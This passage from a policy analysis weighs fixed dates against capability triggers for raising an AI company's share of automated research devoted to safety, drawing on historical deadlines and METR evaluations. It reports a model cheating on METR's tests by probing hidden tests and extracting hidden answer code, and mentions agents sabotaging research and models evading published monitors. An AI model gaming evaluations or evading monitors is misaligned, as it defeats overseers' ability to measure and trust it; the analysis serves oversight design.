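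An independent body could make the declaration instead. IFP wants CAISI to be able to place staff inside the companies, and Chan and colleagues compare embedded auditors to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Bengio and colleagues would require developers to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. Under the same rule, the safety share would rise unless the company could show that it was still below the threshold. A company with weak models could show this easily, and in doubtful cases the share would rise.

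The last requirement is labour that can move at short notice. At 400 units of total labour, each 5-point step in the example schedule moves 20 units to safety. A trigger that raises the share from 12 to 30 percent in one day moves 72 units and gives the safety teams two and a half times as much agent labour to direct. Unless the teams have projects and tests ready, much of that labour would go to waste.

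The Carnegie Endowment argues that if-then commitments encourage this sort of preparation, because a company can forecast when its models will reach a threshold and staff its teams in time. Anthropic, for example, said that several teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of meeting its stricter standard in time. But those teams were preparing for a forecast date, and their preparation will be late if the models reach the threshold sooner. The AI Futures Project would start a trial safety floor of 5 to 20 percent now, before any trigger fires. It would also have the government vet auditors and settle their access in advance.

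## The case for combining a date with a trigger

A calendar schedule works badly if AI progress departs from the forecast behind the dates, and an event trigger works badly if nobody notices, or admits, that AI systems have passed the threshold. A company could use both, so that one can still work when the other fails. But some combinations fail whenever either part does, so it matters how the drafter joins them. No AI company appears to have combined the two for its safety share. The best evidence comes from governments and a central bank that combined dates with conditions, or swapped one for the other, for other purposes.

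### Four combined rules

Let D be the date and T the day the trigger takes effect. The trigger takes effect when somebody declares that its condition holds, which may happen long after the condition becomes true, or never.

Under a "whichever comes first" rule, the safety share rises at the earlier of D and T. D is then a backstop date, so the share rises on D even if the trigger hasn't fired. This guards against a trigger that fires late or never, and against a date that turns out to be too late. The drawback is that the company must accept an increase on D even if AI progress has stalled. Anthropic's 2024 timetable for testing its models had this form, since fast growth in a model's effective compute could bring an assessment forward.

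Under a "whichever comes last" rule, the share rises only once the date has passed and the trigger condition holds. This guards against raising the share too early, when there is little danger or when the safety teams couldn't use the labour. But it gives less protection against raising the share too late than the date or the trigger alone would, because a failure of either one keeps the share down.

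With a postponable date, the company raises the share on D unless it produces evidence, of a kind described in advance, that the increase isn't needed yet. Like "whichever comes last", this guards against a pointless increase. But if people can't agree whether AI systems have reached the threshold, the share still goes up, whereas under "whichever comes last" it would stay where it is.

Finally, a company could commit to the early steps of a schedule and treat the later ones as provisional. Reviewers would reset the later steps on dates the company sets in advance. This guards against wrong percentages as well as wrong timing. For example, the reviewers might find that most of the "safety" projects also make models more capable, and change what counts as safety research before the share rises again. However, reviewers with the power to raise the later steps could usually lower them too.

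Suppose a company plans to raise its safety share from 12 percent to 30 percent. The date is 1 January 2028, and the condition is that AI systems lead half of the company's research. The table gives the month in which the share would rise.

| Rule | Half reached in February 2027 and declared in March | Half reached in February 2027 but not declared until January 2029 | Half never reached |
|---|---|---|---|
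| Date alone | January 2028 | January 2028 | January 2028 |
| Trigger alone | March 2027 | January 2029 | Never |
| Whichever comes first | March 2027 | January 2028 | January 2028 |
| Whichever comes last | January 2028 | January 2029 | Never |
| Postponable date | January 2028 | January 2028, unless misleading evidence persuades the judges | Later, for as long as the company can prove its case |
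| Fixed review in July 2027 | As early as July 2027, if the reviewers bring it forward | Depends on what the reviewers discover | Later or never, if the reviewers agree |

The "whichever comes first" rule never raises the safety share later than any other rule in the table, except perhaps where reviewers act on something the trigger missed. Even so, in the middle column the company would spend almost eleven months above the threshold at its old safety share. A backstop date limits the delay but doesn't remove it, and how early to set the date depends on how likely the trigger is to fail. The drawback is that in the last column the company moves 18 percent of its automated research labour to safety although the trigger condition never held.

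### A deadline that waited for viewers

The clearest example of "whichever comes last" is American television's switch from analog to digital broadcasting. In the Balanced Budget Act of 1997, Congress set 31 December 2006 as the end date for the switch. Stations would then return their analog licences to the government, which wanted the airwaves for the emergency services and for sale to other users. Under one exception, which the Congressional Research Service (2006) called critical, a station could keep its analog licence after that date until at least 85 percent of households in its local market could receive digital signals.

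Households bought digital sets more slowly than Congress had hoped. In August 2006 the Congressional Research Service reported that few observers, if any, had believed the country would reach 85 percent by the end of that year. Stations would therefore keep broadcasting both signals after the deadline, and the exception had no end date. The rule probably also gave viewers less reason to prepare, since those who knew about it could wait until most of their neighbours had switched.

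The way officials counted households also mattered. As the Congressional Research Service describes the exception, a household counted as unready if it had no digital set or converter and did not subscribe to a multichannel digital service. A family with an old set and analog cable would apparently have counted as unready. Yet according to Internet News' *DTV Transition Date Set*, fewer than 15 percent of households relied only on over-the-air broadcasts, and cable and satellite companies could convert the digital signal for everyone else. If Congress had counted the households that would still have television after the switch, many markets might already have met the condition. A drafter who writes "AI systems lead half of the research" also has to decide what counts as leading, and that decision could move T by years.

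Congress dropped the condition in the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005, which set a "date certain" of 17 February 2009. Expected auction revenue gave it a strong reason to want a fixed date. Internet News reported that Republican leaders wanted money to reduce the deficit, and that legislators expected an auction of the analog airwaves to raise $10 billion to $20 billion. No government or company would collect a comparable sum when a safety share rose. Congress also paid for preparation, with a programme to help people get converter boxes and up to $5 million to tell them about the change.

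Congress did postpone the fixed date once. In early 2009 the converter programme reached its spending limit and had a waiting list, so Congress passed a law moving the switch-off back just under four months to 12 June 2009, when full-power stations ended their analog broadcasts. That delay had a definite end, whereas the 1997 exception could have continued for as long as 15 percent of a market's households remained unready. A station could also have used the exception without a new law, by showing that enough of its viewers were unready.

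An AI company might want a similar exception for its safety share. It could promise 30 percent from January 2028 or when its safety teams are ready to use the labour, whichever comes later. Waiting would keep unprepared teams from wasting much of the labour, but the exception would also let the company delay the increase indefinitely by doing little to prepare them. Unlike television stations, which didn't control how many digital sets their viewers bought, the company decides how many people its safety teams hire and how much time they spend preparing.

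### A start date with entry criteria

The countries that planned the euro used a fixed date as a fallback for a condition. Article 109j of the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, reproduced in CVCE's *Article from the Treaty on European Union relating to the convergence criteria* (2012), required national leaders to decide by the end of 1996 whether a majority of member states were fit to adopt a single currency and, if it was appropriate to go ahead, to set a starting date. If nobody had set a date by the end of 1997, the single currency would start on 1 January 1999.

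The start therefore followed a "whichever comes first" rule. In 1996 the leaders could go ahead only if a majority of states qualified. For a 1999 start, the treaty's drafters dropped this requirement, which could have made the backstop date useless. The leaders only had to confirm, before 1 July 1998, which states met the conditions, and those states would begin without the others. In Hansard (1994), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the minister Lord Henley explains to the House of Lords that the date would apply by default, but only to the states that the Council of leaders judged fit.

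A state had to meet four entry criteria. It needed inflation not much above that of the three best performers, public finances without an excessive deficit, and long-term interest rates that suggested its progress would last. It also had to keep its currency within the normal limits of the European exchange-rate system for at least two years without devaluing.

In December 1996 EU leaders found that most member states didn't qualify for the single currency. The backstop date of 1 January 1999 then applied, and in May 1998 the leaders confirmed eleven of the fifteen member states to start on that date. Britain and Denmark had negotiated the right to stay out. Greece and Sweden failed the criteria, and Greece joined in 2001.

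The leaders applied the criteria generously. The reference value for public debt was 60 percent of a country's annual output, and the debts of Belgium and Italy were about twice that. Both countries joined, because the treaty allowed a higher figure if the debt was falling towards 60 percent at a satisfactory pace. Italy had also rejoined the exchange-rate system less than two years before the decision, in November 1996.

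The fixed date may have put pressure on the leaders to overlook the conditions, since they could hardly launch a European currency without Italy and Belgium and had no time left to wait for better figures. But the date also put pressure on governments to meet the conditions. Italy cut its budget deficit from nearly 7 percent of output in 1996 to under 3 percent in 1997, partly with a one-off tax. It is hard to know how much of that cut would have happened without a deadline, though the timing suggests that the deadline helped.

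A company a year behind the leader might object to raising its safety share on the leader's timetable. Separating the starting date from the entry criteria could resolve this objection. The backstop date would apply to the whole industry, but a company could stay at 12 percent by showing that its models were well below the threshold. Independent judges would need to assess such claims. In 1998 the leaders who applied the criteria were mostly committed to the project and had political reasons to let their neighbours in. AI companies that judged each other might be just as lenient about exemptions, since each might later want one itself.

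The comparison is weaker on whether a backstop date would hold. Member states could change the Maastricht date only by amending a treaty that all of them had ratified, while a company's board can amend its own policy at its next meeting. Most of the governments also wanted the single currency, whereas a company that has promised to move agents away from capability research may not want to do so when the date arrives.

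### How Europe dropped a trigger and kept the dates

The European Union's AI Act is a more recent example. Its legislators considered combining a date with a trigger, then rejected the idea. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. The most demanding duties cover "high-risk" systems, which are either systems with certain listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, or safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for the regulated products.

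By late 2025, preparations were behind schedule. The technical standards that companies were supposed to rely on were unfinished, and some member states hadn't named the authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published that November, would link the start of the duties to the arrival of standards, specifications or official guidance. Once the Commission had decided that enough of this support was available, the duties would start six months later for the listed uses and twelve months later for the regulated products. They would start no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

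This was another "whichever comes first" rule, but the lead times limited the trigger's effect. To bring the duties forward from their backstop dates, the Commission would have had to make its decision before 2 June 2027 for the listed uses and before 2 August 2027 for regulated products.

Even groups that wanted a delay disagreed about the trigger. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the positions. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the rules' start date to depend on standards and guidance, which small firms would need in order to comply. Two telecoms associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, asked for a full year after the standards were in place. The technology association CCIA Europe proposed fixed dates instead, the same as the Commission's backstop dates. Non-governmental organisations and members of the public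 who answered the Commission's consultation disputed the need for any new timetable.

Several supporters of the trigger therefore valued it because it could hold the duties back. An event trigger for the safety share would normally bring an increase forward when AI systems became more dangerous. But it could attract similar support from people who expect it never to fire, and they may withdraw their support if the drafter then adds a backstop date.

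The legislators adopted the dates without the trigger. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts the duties on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for the regulated products, a delay of 12 months. Those dates apply regardless of when the standards are ready.

The legislators didn't directly explain why they dropped the trigger. The preamble attributes the postponement to standards and national authorities not being ready on time. It also says the Commission should have its support ready in time, to provide legal certainty and avoid further delays. Legal certainty is a plausible reason for the fixed dates too. Under the proposal, a company making a system for one of the listed uses might have had only six months' notice of when its duties would begin. The public would have benefited from that uncertainty only if the Commission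 had finished its work early, bringing the duties forward, and the Commission was already late.

An AI company should give this last reason less weight. The European trigger measured whether people were ready to comply, and the benefit of starting early if they were ready was modest. A trigger for the safety share would measure how dangerous AI systems had become. With only a fixed date, a company could still be at the lower share when it most needed the higher one. So the legislators' choice is better evidence that businesses and officials value certainty than that a trigger adds nothing to a date.

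The episode also gives some idea of what it takes to move a legal date. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Council and Parliament adopted their negotiating positions in March 2026 and reached agreement on 7 May, and Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June. The new law came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the postponed duties were originally due to start. Companies preparing for 2 August spent eight months not knowing whether they needed to, and those that had counted on a postponement turned out to be right.

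To make the new dates more reliable, the legislators also set dates for some of the preparation. The Commission has to publish guidelines on how the Act fits with other product laws by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring systems after their release by 2 September 2027. The second deadline leaves only three months before the first duties start, but an AI company could still copy the idea. If the safety share is to rise in January 2028, the company could require its safety teams to have project proposals and tests ready by the previous July, and publish whether they did. A missed July date would give outsiders six months' warning that the company was likely to waste the labour or ask for a delay.

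Elsewhere in the same law, the legislators did combine dates with events. A high-risk system already on the market before the duties start is exempt until somebody changes its design significantly. The duties therefore apply from the start date or the redesign, whichever comes last, and a system that nobody redesigns could stay exempt for good. For systems meant for public authorities, the legislators closed this gap with a final deadline of 2 August 2030. A company that processes sensitive personal data to correct bias in a system must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. In both cases, the company can usually tell when the event has happened. Deciding whether Europe has enough standards overall would have required much more judgement, and so would deciding whether AI systems lead half of a company's research.

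### When a threshold arrives early

Within two years, the US Federal Reserve used both a date and a measured condition to persuade households and businesses that borrowing would stay cheap. It had cut its main interest rate almost to zero after the financial crisis, and in August 2011 it announced that it expected to keep the rate there at least through mid-2013. In January 2012 it changed the date to late 2014, and that September it changed it again to mid-2015.

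Each time the date changed, investors couldn't be sure why. A later date could mean that the central bank had become more pessimistic about the economy, or that it had decided to keep rates low for longer even as the economy recovered. These have opposite implications for a business deciding whether to invest. Similarly, if an AI company postponed an increase in its safety share, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had good evidence that danger was further away or just wanted to keep more of its agents on other work.

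In December 2012 the Federal Reserve replaced its mid-2015 date with economic thresholds. It would keep the rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent, it expected inflation one to two years ahead to be no more than 2.5 percent, and longer-term inflation expectations remained stable. It described these thresholds as consistent with the earlier date.

The Federal Reserve's thresholds turned out not to match the old date. Unemployment had fallen to 6.3 percent by April 2014, 16 months after the announcement, when the old date had implied it would take about 30. The Federal Reserve had dropped the thresholds a month earlier, with unemployment at 6.7 percent, and replaced them with a promise to consider a wide range of information. Part of the fall had come from people who stopped looking for work, so the rate made the labour market appear healthier than it was.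 The Federal Reserve didn't raise interest rates until December 2015, when unemployment was 5 percent.

The Federal Reserve technically kept its word, since it had promised low rates "at least" until the date or the threshold and had stressed that reaching 6.5 percent would not oblige it to act. But its experience suggests that a trigger is hard to match to a date. The economists involved had decades of monthly unemployment figures, and the rate was less than one and a half points from the threshold, yet their forecast of when it would cross was still off by more than a year. A company that chooses "half of research" because it expects to get there in early 2028 has only a few months of data, from an index it designed itself. It should expect a larger error, in either direction. If the date itself matters to the company, for example because of a planned hiring round, it should write the date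 into the rule as well.

The example also suggests some caution about reviews. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee has eight scheduled meetings a year, so it could reconsider its guidance every few weeks and change it when the unemployment rate became misleading. This was probably better than following a number that no longer measured what the committee had intended. The same freedom would be more dangerous for a safety share, because the managers who reviewed it might lose a large part of their capability research, whereas the committee's members didn't lose money or staff by deciding to raise interest rates.

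A company could reduce this risk by deciding in advance what happens if a review ends without agreement. If the scheduled increase goes ahead unless the reviewers vote to change it, people who want a delay have to assemble a majority and give reasons, whereas if the increase needs the reviewers' approval, the reviewers can prevent it by doing nothing. The Maastricht Treaty used the first arrangement for the start of the single currency, which went ahead even though leaders failed to agree on an earlier date.

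### A smaller increase on the date

A backstop date removes one of a trigger's main attractions, which is that sceptics can accept it. In the earlier example, the manager who gave the trigger a 10 percent chance of firing expected an average increase of only about 2 points. If the company adds a backstop date with the same 30 percent share, he can expect the full 18-point increase eventually, so he has as much reason to object as he would to a date alone.

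The date can bring a smaller increase than the trigger. The company could promise a safety share of 20 percent on 1 January 2028 whatever happens, and 30 percent as soon as AI systems lead half of its research. The manager who put the chance at 90 percent would expect an average increase of 17 points, and the one who put it at 10 percent would expect 9. The sceptic gives up more than under the trigger alone, but half as much as under a full backstop.

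The smaller backstop would give the company less protection. In the earlier example schedule, total automated research labour reaches 400 units by January 2028. A 12 percent share would provide 48 units of safety labour, 20 percent would provide 80, and 30 percent would provide 120. If AI systems had passed the threshold without anyone declaring it, the 20 percent backstop would provide two-thirds of the safety labour that the company had thought necessary past that point. The company could add further dated steps so that an undetected danger would not leave it at 20 percent for long.

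A sceptic might also accept a backstop more readily if the company could postpone it when the evidence supported a delay. For instance, the company could delay the increase by six months if an outside evaluator with access to its records found that AI systems led less than 40 percent of its research. The company could request another delay after the six months. But the rule would need a limit, perhaps two postponements, or it would resemble the television exception of 1997. With a limit of two, the share would reach 20 percent no later than January 2029.

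The evaluator would need better access than outsiders have had so far, but this rule gives the company a reason to grant it. A company that wants to avoid the increase benefits from missing evidence under a trigger, but with a postponable date it would have to open its records to get a six-month delay.

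## Measurement disputes and gaming under each rule

Evaluators who can see all of a company's records may still disagree about how much of its research is safety work. Under an event trigger, they may also disagree about how capable its AI systems are. A calendar schedule removes only the disagreement about capability, and it leaves the safety share as the one number a company gains by manipulating. Whether that is an improvement depends on how easily a company can fake the share.

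### One model, three time horizons

Suppose a company promises to raise its safety share from 12 to 30 percent once one of its models has a time horizon of 40 hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. METR publishes a widely shared series of these measurements. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes METR's test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

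In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

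The result depended on what METR did with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval | Past 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes, on the central estimate |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None published | Yes |

The company's safety share would be 12 percent under the standard method and 30 percent under the other two. If the company had 400 units of automated research labour, the choice of scoring method would determine whether 72 of them worked on safety.

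Counting the attempts as failures seems right, because a model that copies the answer hasn't done the work. But the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Discarding the attempts avoids guessing whether it could have, but left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes probably exaggerates the model's research ability, though finding the exploits also took some skill, of a kind that matters to anyone worried about agents escaping their controls. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust.

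The company could avoid the argument by writing METR's standard method into the trigger beforehand. The score would then be 11.3 hours, and the share would stay at 12 percent. But that method gives a lower score to a model that cheats more, so cheating would delay the increase in safety research, which seems backwards. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so whoever writes them could change the score without changing the model.

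The result also depends on the burden of proof. If the share rises only when the whole interval is above 40 hours, it wouldn't rise under the standard method or with the cheating attempts discarded. If it rises unless the company can show that the whole interval is below 40 hours, it would rise even under the standard method, because that interval runs up to 40.

METR relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, which led it to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models and wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. It concluded that the model didn't meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that the model didn't reach the "High" threshold either. This approach was sensible when neither organisation thought the model was near the threshold. It would be much less convincing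 if the model were close and 72 units of labour depended on the answer.

A lower threshold would have been easier to measure. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were 16 hours or longer, so METR gave no precise estimates above that length. All three scoring methods put GPT-5.6 Sol past an 8-hour threshold, for example. But Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had already reached roughly the same level as Sol's lowest score, so an 8-hour trigger would probably have fired before Sol. A company that wants its trigger to fire in the future may have to choose a threshold that nobody can measure well yet.

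METR has since extended its tests, but its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a trigger based on coding could fire while one based on research judgement was still far from its threshold, and it isn't obvious which tracks the danger better.

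The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and greatly overstate what AI systems can do in real research. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If Naam is right, a coding trigger based on benchmark time horizons could fire too early. A company could base its trigger on real work instead, but it would then supply the data that determines whether the trigger fires.

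### A company as judge of its own threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how measurement can go wrong even when no model cheats. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July 2026, which has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

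Anthropic said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. After an 11-week investigation, METR then estimated that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The threshold of 2 is well inside that interval. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

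These statements don't flatly contradict each other, because Anthropic's denial came before the last few months of data. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also looked back at the company's models as of 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but still thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. METR's review of the previous report, from February, had found that Anthropic didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

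The estimate also depends on which models count. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders can't include a model they don't know about. They also can't check the second condition. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up, but most of the reasoning behind that guess is redacted.

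Anthropic has acknowledged the incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. Williams and Freund report that the company gave this incentive as a reason for changing its policy, since a higher capability level could require very costly safeguards or a pause under the old version.

Outside evaluation helps, but so far it hasn't been designed to enforce a trigger. METR (2026) says that its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5 were not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says it did not change any conclusions in response to OpenAI's review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

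A trigger that fires when AI systems lead half of the research would be at least as easy to influence. On Epoch AI's scale, the difference between an AI that "collaborates" and one that "leads" is mostly how closely a person directs it. A company at 49 percent could have its staff approve a few more steps in each project, so that more of the work counted as collaboration. This might be a good outcome if staff really checked those steps, but approving them without checking would only change the score.

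A calendar schedule avoids all of these arguments, but when the date arrives, someone has to verify that the safety share is as high as the company promised.

### How to meet a share on paper

Suppose a company's agents do 1,000 hours of research in a week, and 100 of those hours are safety work. The safety share is 10 percent. Another 150 hours go to dual-use work, which makes models both safer and more capable. For example, training a model not to cheat makes it easier to trust and also more useful to customers. If the company relabels those 150 hours as safety work, its share rises to 250 out of 1,000, or 25 percent, even though the agents are doing the same work as before. On the example schedule, relabeling alone would meet every requirement until 1 January 2028.

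The company might not even be lying about how much of its research is safety work. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capability work. It thinks regulators will find the two very hard to separate, because the work is ambiguous and the company knows much more about it than they do. Monitoring the chips doesn't solve this. Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one, but safety and capability experiments can each involve either.

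Requiring a company to recalculate its past figures whenever it changes its definition would partly solve this. In the example, the old share would also become 25 percent, and the apparent increase would vanish. Recalculating works for a sudden change in the definition, but not if staff gradually start to describe new capability projects as safety projects, because those projects have no earlier label to compare.

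The company could also shrink the total. If it reclassified 600 hours of capability research as "product engineering", the 100 hours of safety work would be a quarter of the remaining 400. Or it could move capability research outside the company. The AI Futures Project raises this concern about its floor for customer compute, since an outside firm could use a company's models to generate training data and send it back. The project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside. A schedule that measures safety against research compute needs a similar rule, because the same kind of outsourcing would remove capability work from the total.

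A company can also game a share measured in agent-hours by giving safety teams weaker models. Suppose it moves 150 of its 1,000 agent-hours from capability research to safety, but runs all 250 safety hours on a small model that needs a tenth as much compute per hour. The safety share rises from 10 to 25 percent of agent-hours but falls from 10 to about 3 percent of compute, because safety now uses the equivalent of 25 large-model hours against 750 for everything else.

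Counting compute prevents this but rewards waste, since a team could use up its allocation by rerunning the same test far more than necessary. It also undercounts some useful work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caution that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research depends more on human expertise. A better rule would probably count compute and separately require that safety teams have access to the same models as capability teams.

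The averaging period also leaves room for manipulation. If only the deadline day counts, the company can reach 20 percent on 1 July and go back to 10 percent on 2 July. Anthropic's published figures cover a single week, which is fine for a first estimate but would be a poor basis for enforcing a promise.

A long measurement period has different problems, especially when total labour is growing. Suppose a company's labour in four successive quarters is 100, 141, 200 and 283 units. A steady 25 percent safety share would provide 181 units of safety work over the year. If the rule averages the four quarterly percentages, the company could devote 60 percent of its labour to safety in the first quarter, 40 percent in the second and none in the last two. The average would still be 25 percent, but the company would do only 116 units of safety work because its labour was smallest in the first two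 quarters. If the rule uses the year's total labour instead, the company must do all 181 units but can leave them until the last quarter. A monthly minimum would prevent both tactics.

Finally, a company can do extra capability work before the date. The AI Futures Project warns that companies facing a pause in training might generate data in advance and use it later. A company facing a higher safety share in July could spend June on capability work whose results will still be useful later, such as producing training data, and postpone other tasks. It could also cut any safety work above the current minimum. On the example schedule, a company with a 12 percent share could drop to 10 percent until the end of March 2027, reducing its safety teams' labour by a sixth without breaking the promise.

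The minimum already in force limits how much a company can gain by rushing capability research before an increase, and 5-point steps give it less reason to rush than a single jump from 12 to 30 percent. But a fixed date makes the problem worse than a trigger does, because the company knows exactly when the increase will come and rushing won't bring it forward. Under a trigger, the company can't be sure how much time it has left, and rushing is likely to bring the threshold closer.

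### Publishing everything done under the floor

To counter relabelling, the AI Futures Project proposes that any research a company counts toward the safety floor be public, whatever the company calls it. By default, the company would publish the results of every job run on the compute it counted, along with all the code except parts exempted in advance. It could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside AI safety nonprofits.

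Requiring companies to publish their safety research is meant to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose 150 hours of capability research would put a company two weeks ahead of its rivals. If it does this work outside the safety floor, it can keep the results secret and keep the lead. If it relabels the work as safety research, it still pays for all the compute, but its rivals get the results for free. The company would therefore do better to keep capability research in the secret part of its budget and fill the public part with something else. Auditors mainly have to check that the company has published the work, which is much easier than deciding what the work is for.

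This should deter a company from relabelling its most valuable capability research. The deterrent is weaker for results that help only the company's own systems, and for results that it can exploit for months before anyone else sees them. A drafter should therefore set a short deadline for publication. If the deterrent fails, mislabelled work could do more harm under this rule than if it had stayed secret, because once it is published every other developer can use it, including the least careful.

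Publication also doesn't guarantee that the research is good. A company could meet the minimum safety share with easy, repetitive experiments that are useless to everyone, including its rivals. Outside researchers might notice and embarrass it, but a company with a 25 percent safety share could still be putting much less than 25 percent of its serious research effort into safety.

The main drawback is that the research may become less relevant. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that if companies had to publish everything, they might keep their latest production code and algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid leaking them. Safety teams would then study older or simpler systems. That may be acceptable for general questions about how models learn, but it is a serious problem for work on whether the company's newest agents are sabotaging its research, which depends on the details of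 those agents and the software around them. Publishing exactly how a monitor works could also help a later model evade it.

The exceptions are meant to limit this drawback. A company could withhold code that reveals a model's architecture, for instance, and safety researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would have full access to the records and would make sure that any capability progress still became public. But they would then have to judge what counts as capability progress, which the publication rule was meant to make unnecessary. They would have to make this judgement more often as they allowed more exceptions.

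The AI Futures Project would raise its floor only once the rules worked, but with fixed dates the floor would rise even if companies had found a way around the rules. If the date can't move, the company or regulator should at least test the publication rule well before the first large step.

### Auditors who estimate the capability benefit

Under a second option, which the AI Futures Project describes as competitive with its preferred one, companies would keep their safety research private. Outside auditors would verify that the compute was going to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from using any capability insights from that research in its leading models. The regulator would adjust the floor according to that gain.

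Even honest safety research can advance capabilities substantially. In its projections, the AI Futures Project assumes that a 25 percent safety floor advances capabilities as much as giving another 5 percent of compute to capability research. Since its plan leaves only 5 percent of compute for capability research, this would double the effective amount.

The auditors' estimates could also correct a company's reported share. Suppose the auditors in the relabelling example judged that the 150 dual-use hours advanced capabilities as much as 120 hours of ordinary capability research. A strict rule could then add only the other 30 hours to the original 100 hours of safety work, which would make the share 13 percent instead of 25.

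This option would let safety teams use the newest models and production code without giving anything away to rivals. Its weakness is that, to produce the number 120, auditors have to estimate how much slower capability research would have been without the dual-use work. METR faced the same kind of question when it estimated how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research, and it needed 11 weeks of unusually good access to arrive at a wide range. Auditors of the safety share would have to answer it for many projects, with the company's own researchers as the main experts on each. So this option would bring back, project by project, much of the dispute that a fixed date was meant to avoid.

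For most safety research, the publication rule looks better because it relies more on the company's interests and less on anyone's judgement. Auditors seem more useful for research that would be worthless without production code or dangerous to publish. A company could cap such research at, say, a fifth of its safety share. If the safety share were 25%, errors in the auditors' estimates would then affect at most 5 percentage points.

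### Which disputes a date leaves

A fixed date avoids disputes about whether AI systems have become capable enough, but not disputes about the safety share. Capability disputes are particularly damaging because a threshold is all or nothing. With a trigger at 40 hours, a disagreement about how to score a few long tasks can delay the whole increase from 12 to 30 percent. Disputes about the share are easier to contain. If auditors accept 200 of a company's 250 claimed safety hours and reject 50, the company has a 20 percent share and must make up the other 5 points.

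Once a trigger fires, it leads to the same disputes about the share as a fixed date does, and they may be worse. A company that must find 72 units of safety labour at short notice will be strongly tempted to make up some of them by relabelling other work as safety. A fixed date gives the company time to prepare real safety projects, but it could also use that time to plan the relabelling.

Besides encouraging a rush beforehand, a fixed date makes safety research harder to define. The company has to adopt a definition now that will still make sense in 2028, when agents may be doing kinds of research nobody has thought of yet. The definition will become outdated if it is never revised, but the percentages will mean little if the company can revise it freely. Recalculating past figures after each revision helps, and so would leaving revisions to someone outside the company.

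Before it commits to any dates, the company could find out how serious the problem is by giving two independent auditors the same 1,000 hours of agent records and asking each for the safety share. If they reported 10 and 11 percent, a schedule with 5-point steps would be enforceable. If they reported 10 and 25 percent, the company could pass three of those steps just by choosing its auditor.

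## How uncertain arrival dates affect the choice of date

A company that fixes a date for raising its safety share needs some idea of when AI systems will become dangerous enough to justify the increase. Forecasts differ by decades, and forecasters often revise them by a year or more. But the company can choose a sensible date if it can estimate how likely the danger is to arrive by each possible date, and how much worse it is to raise the share too late than too early.

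### What the forecasts predict

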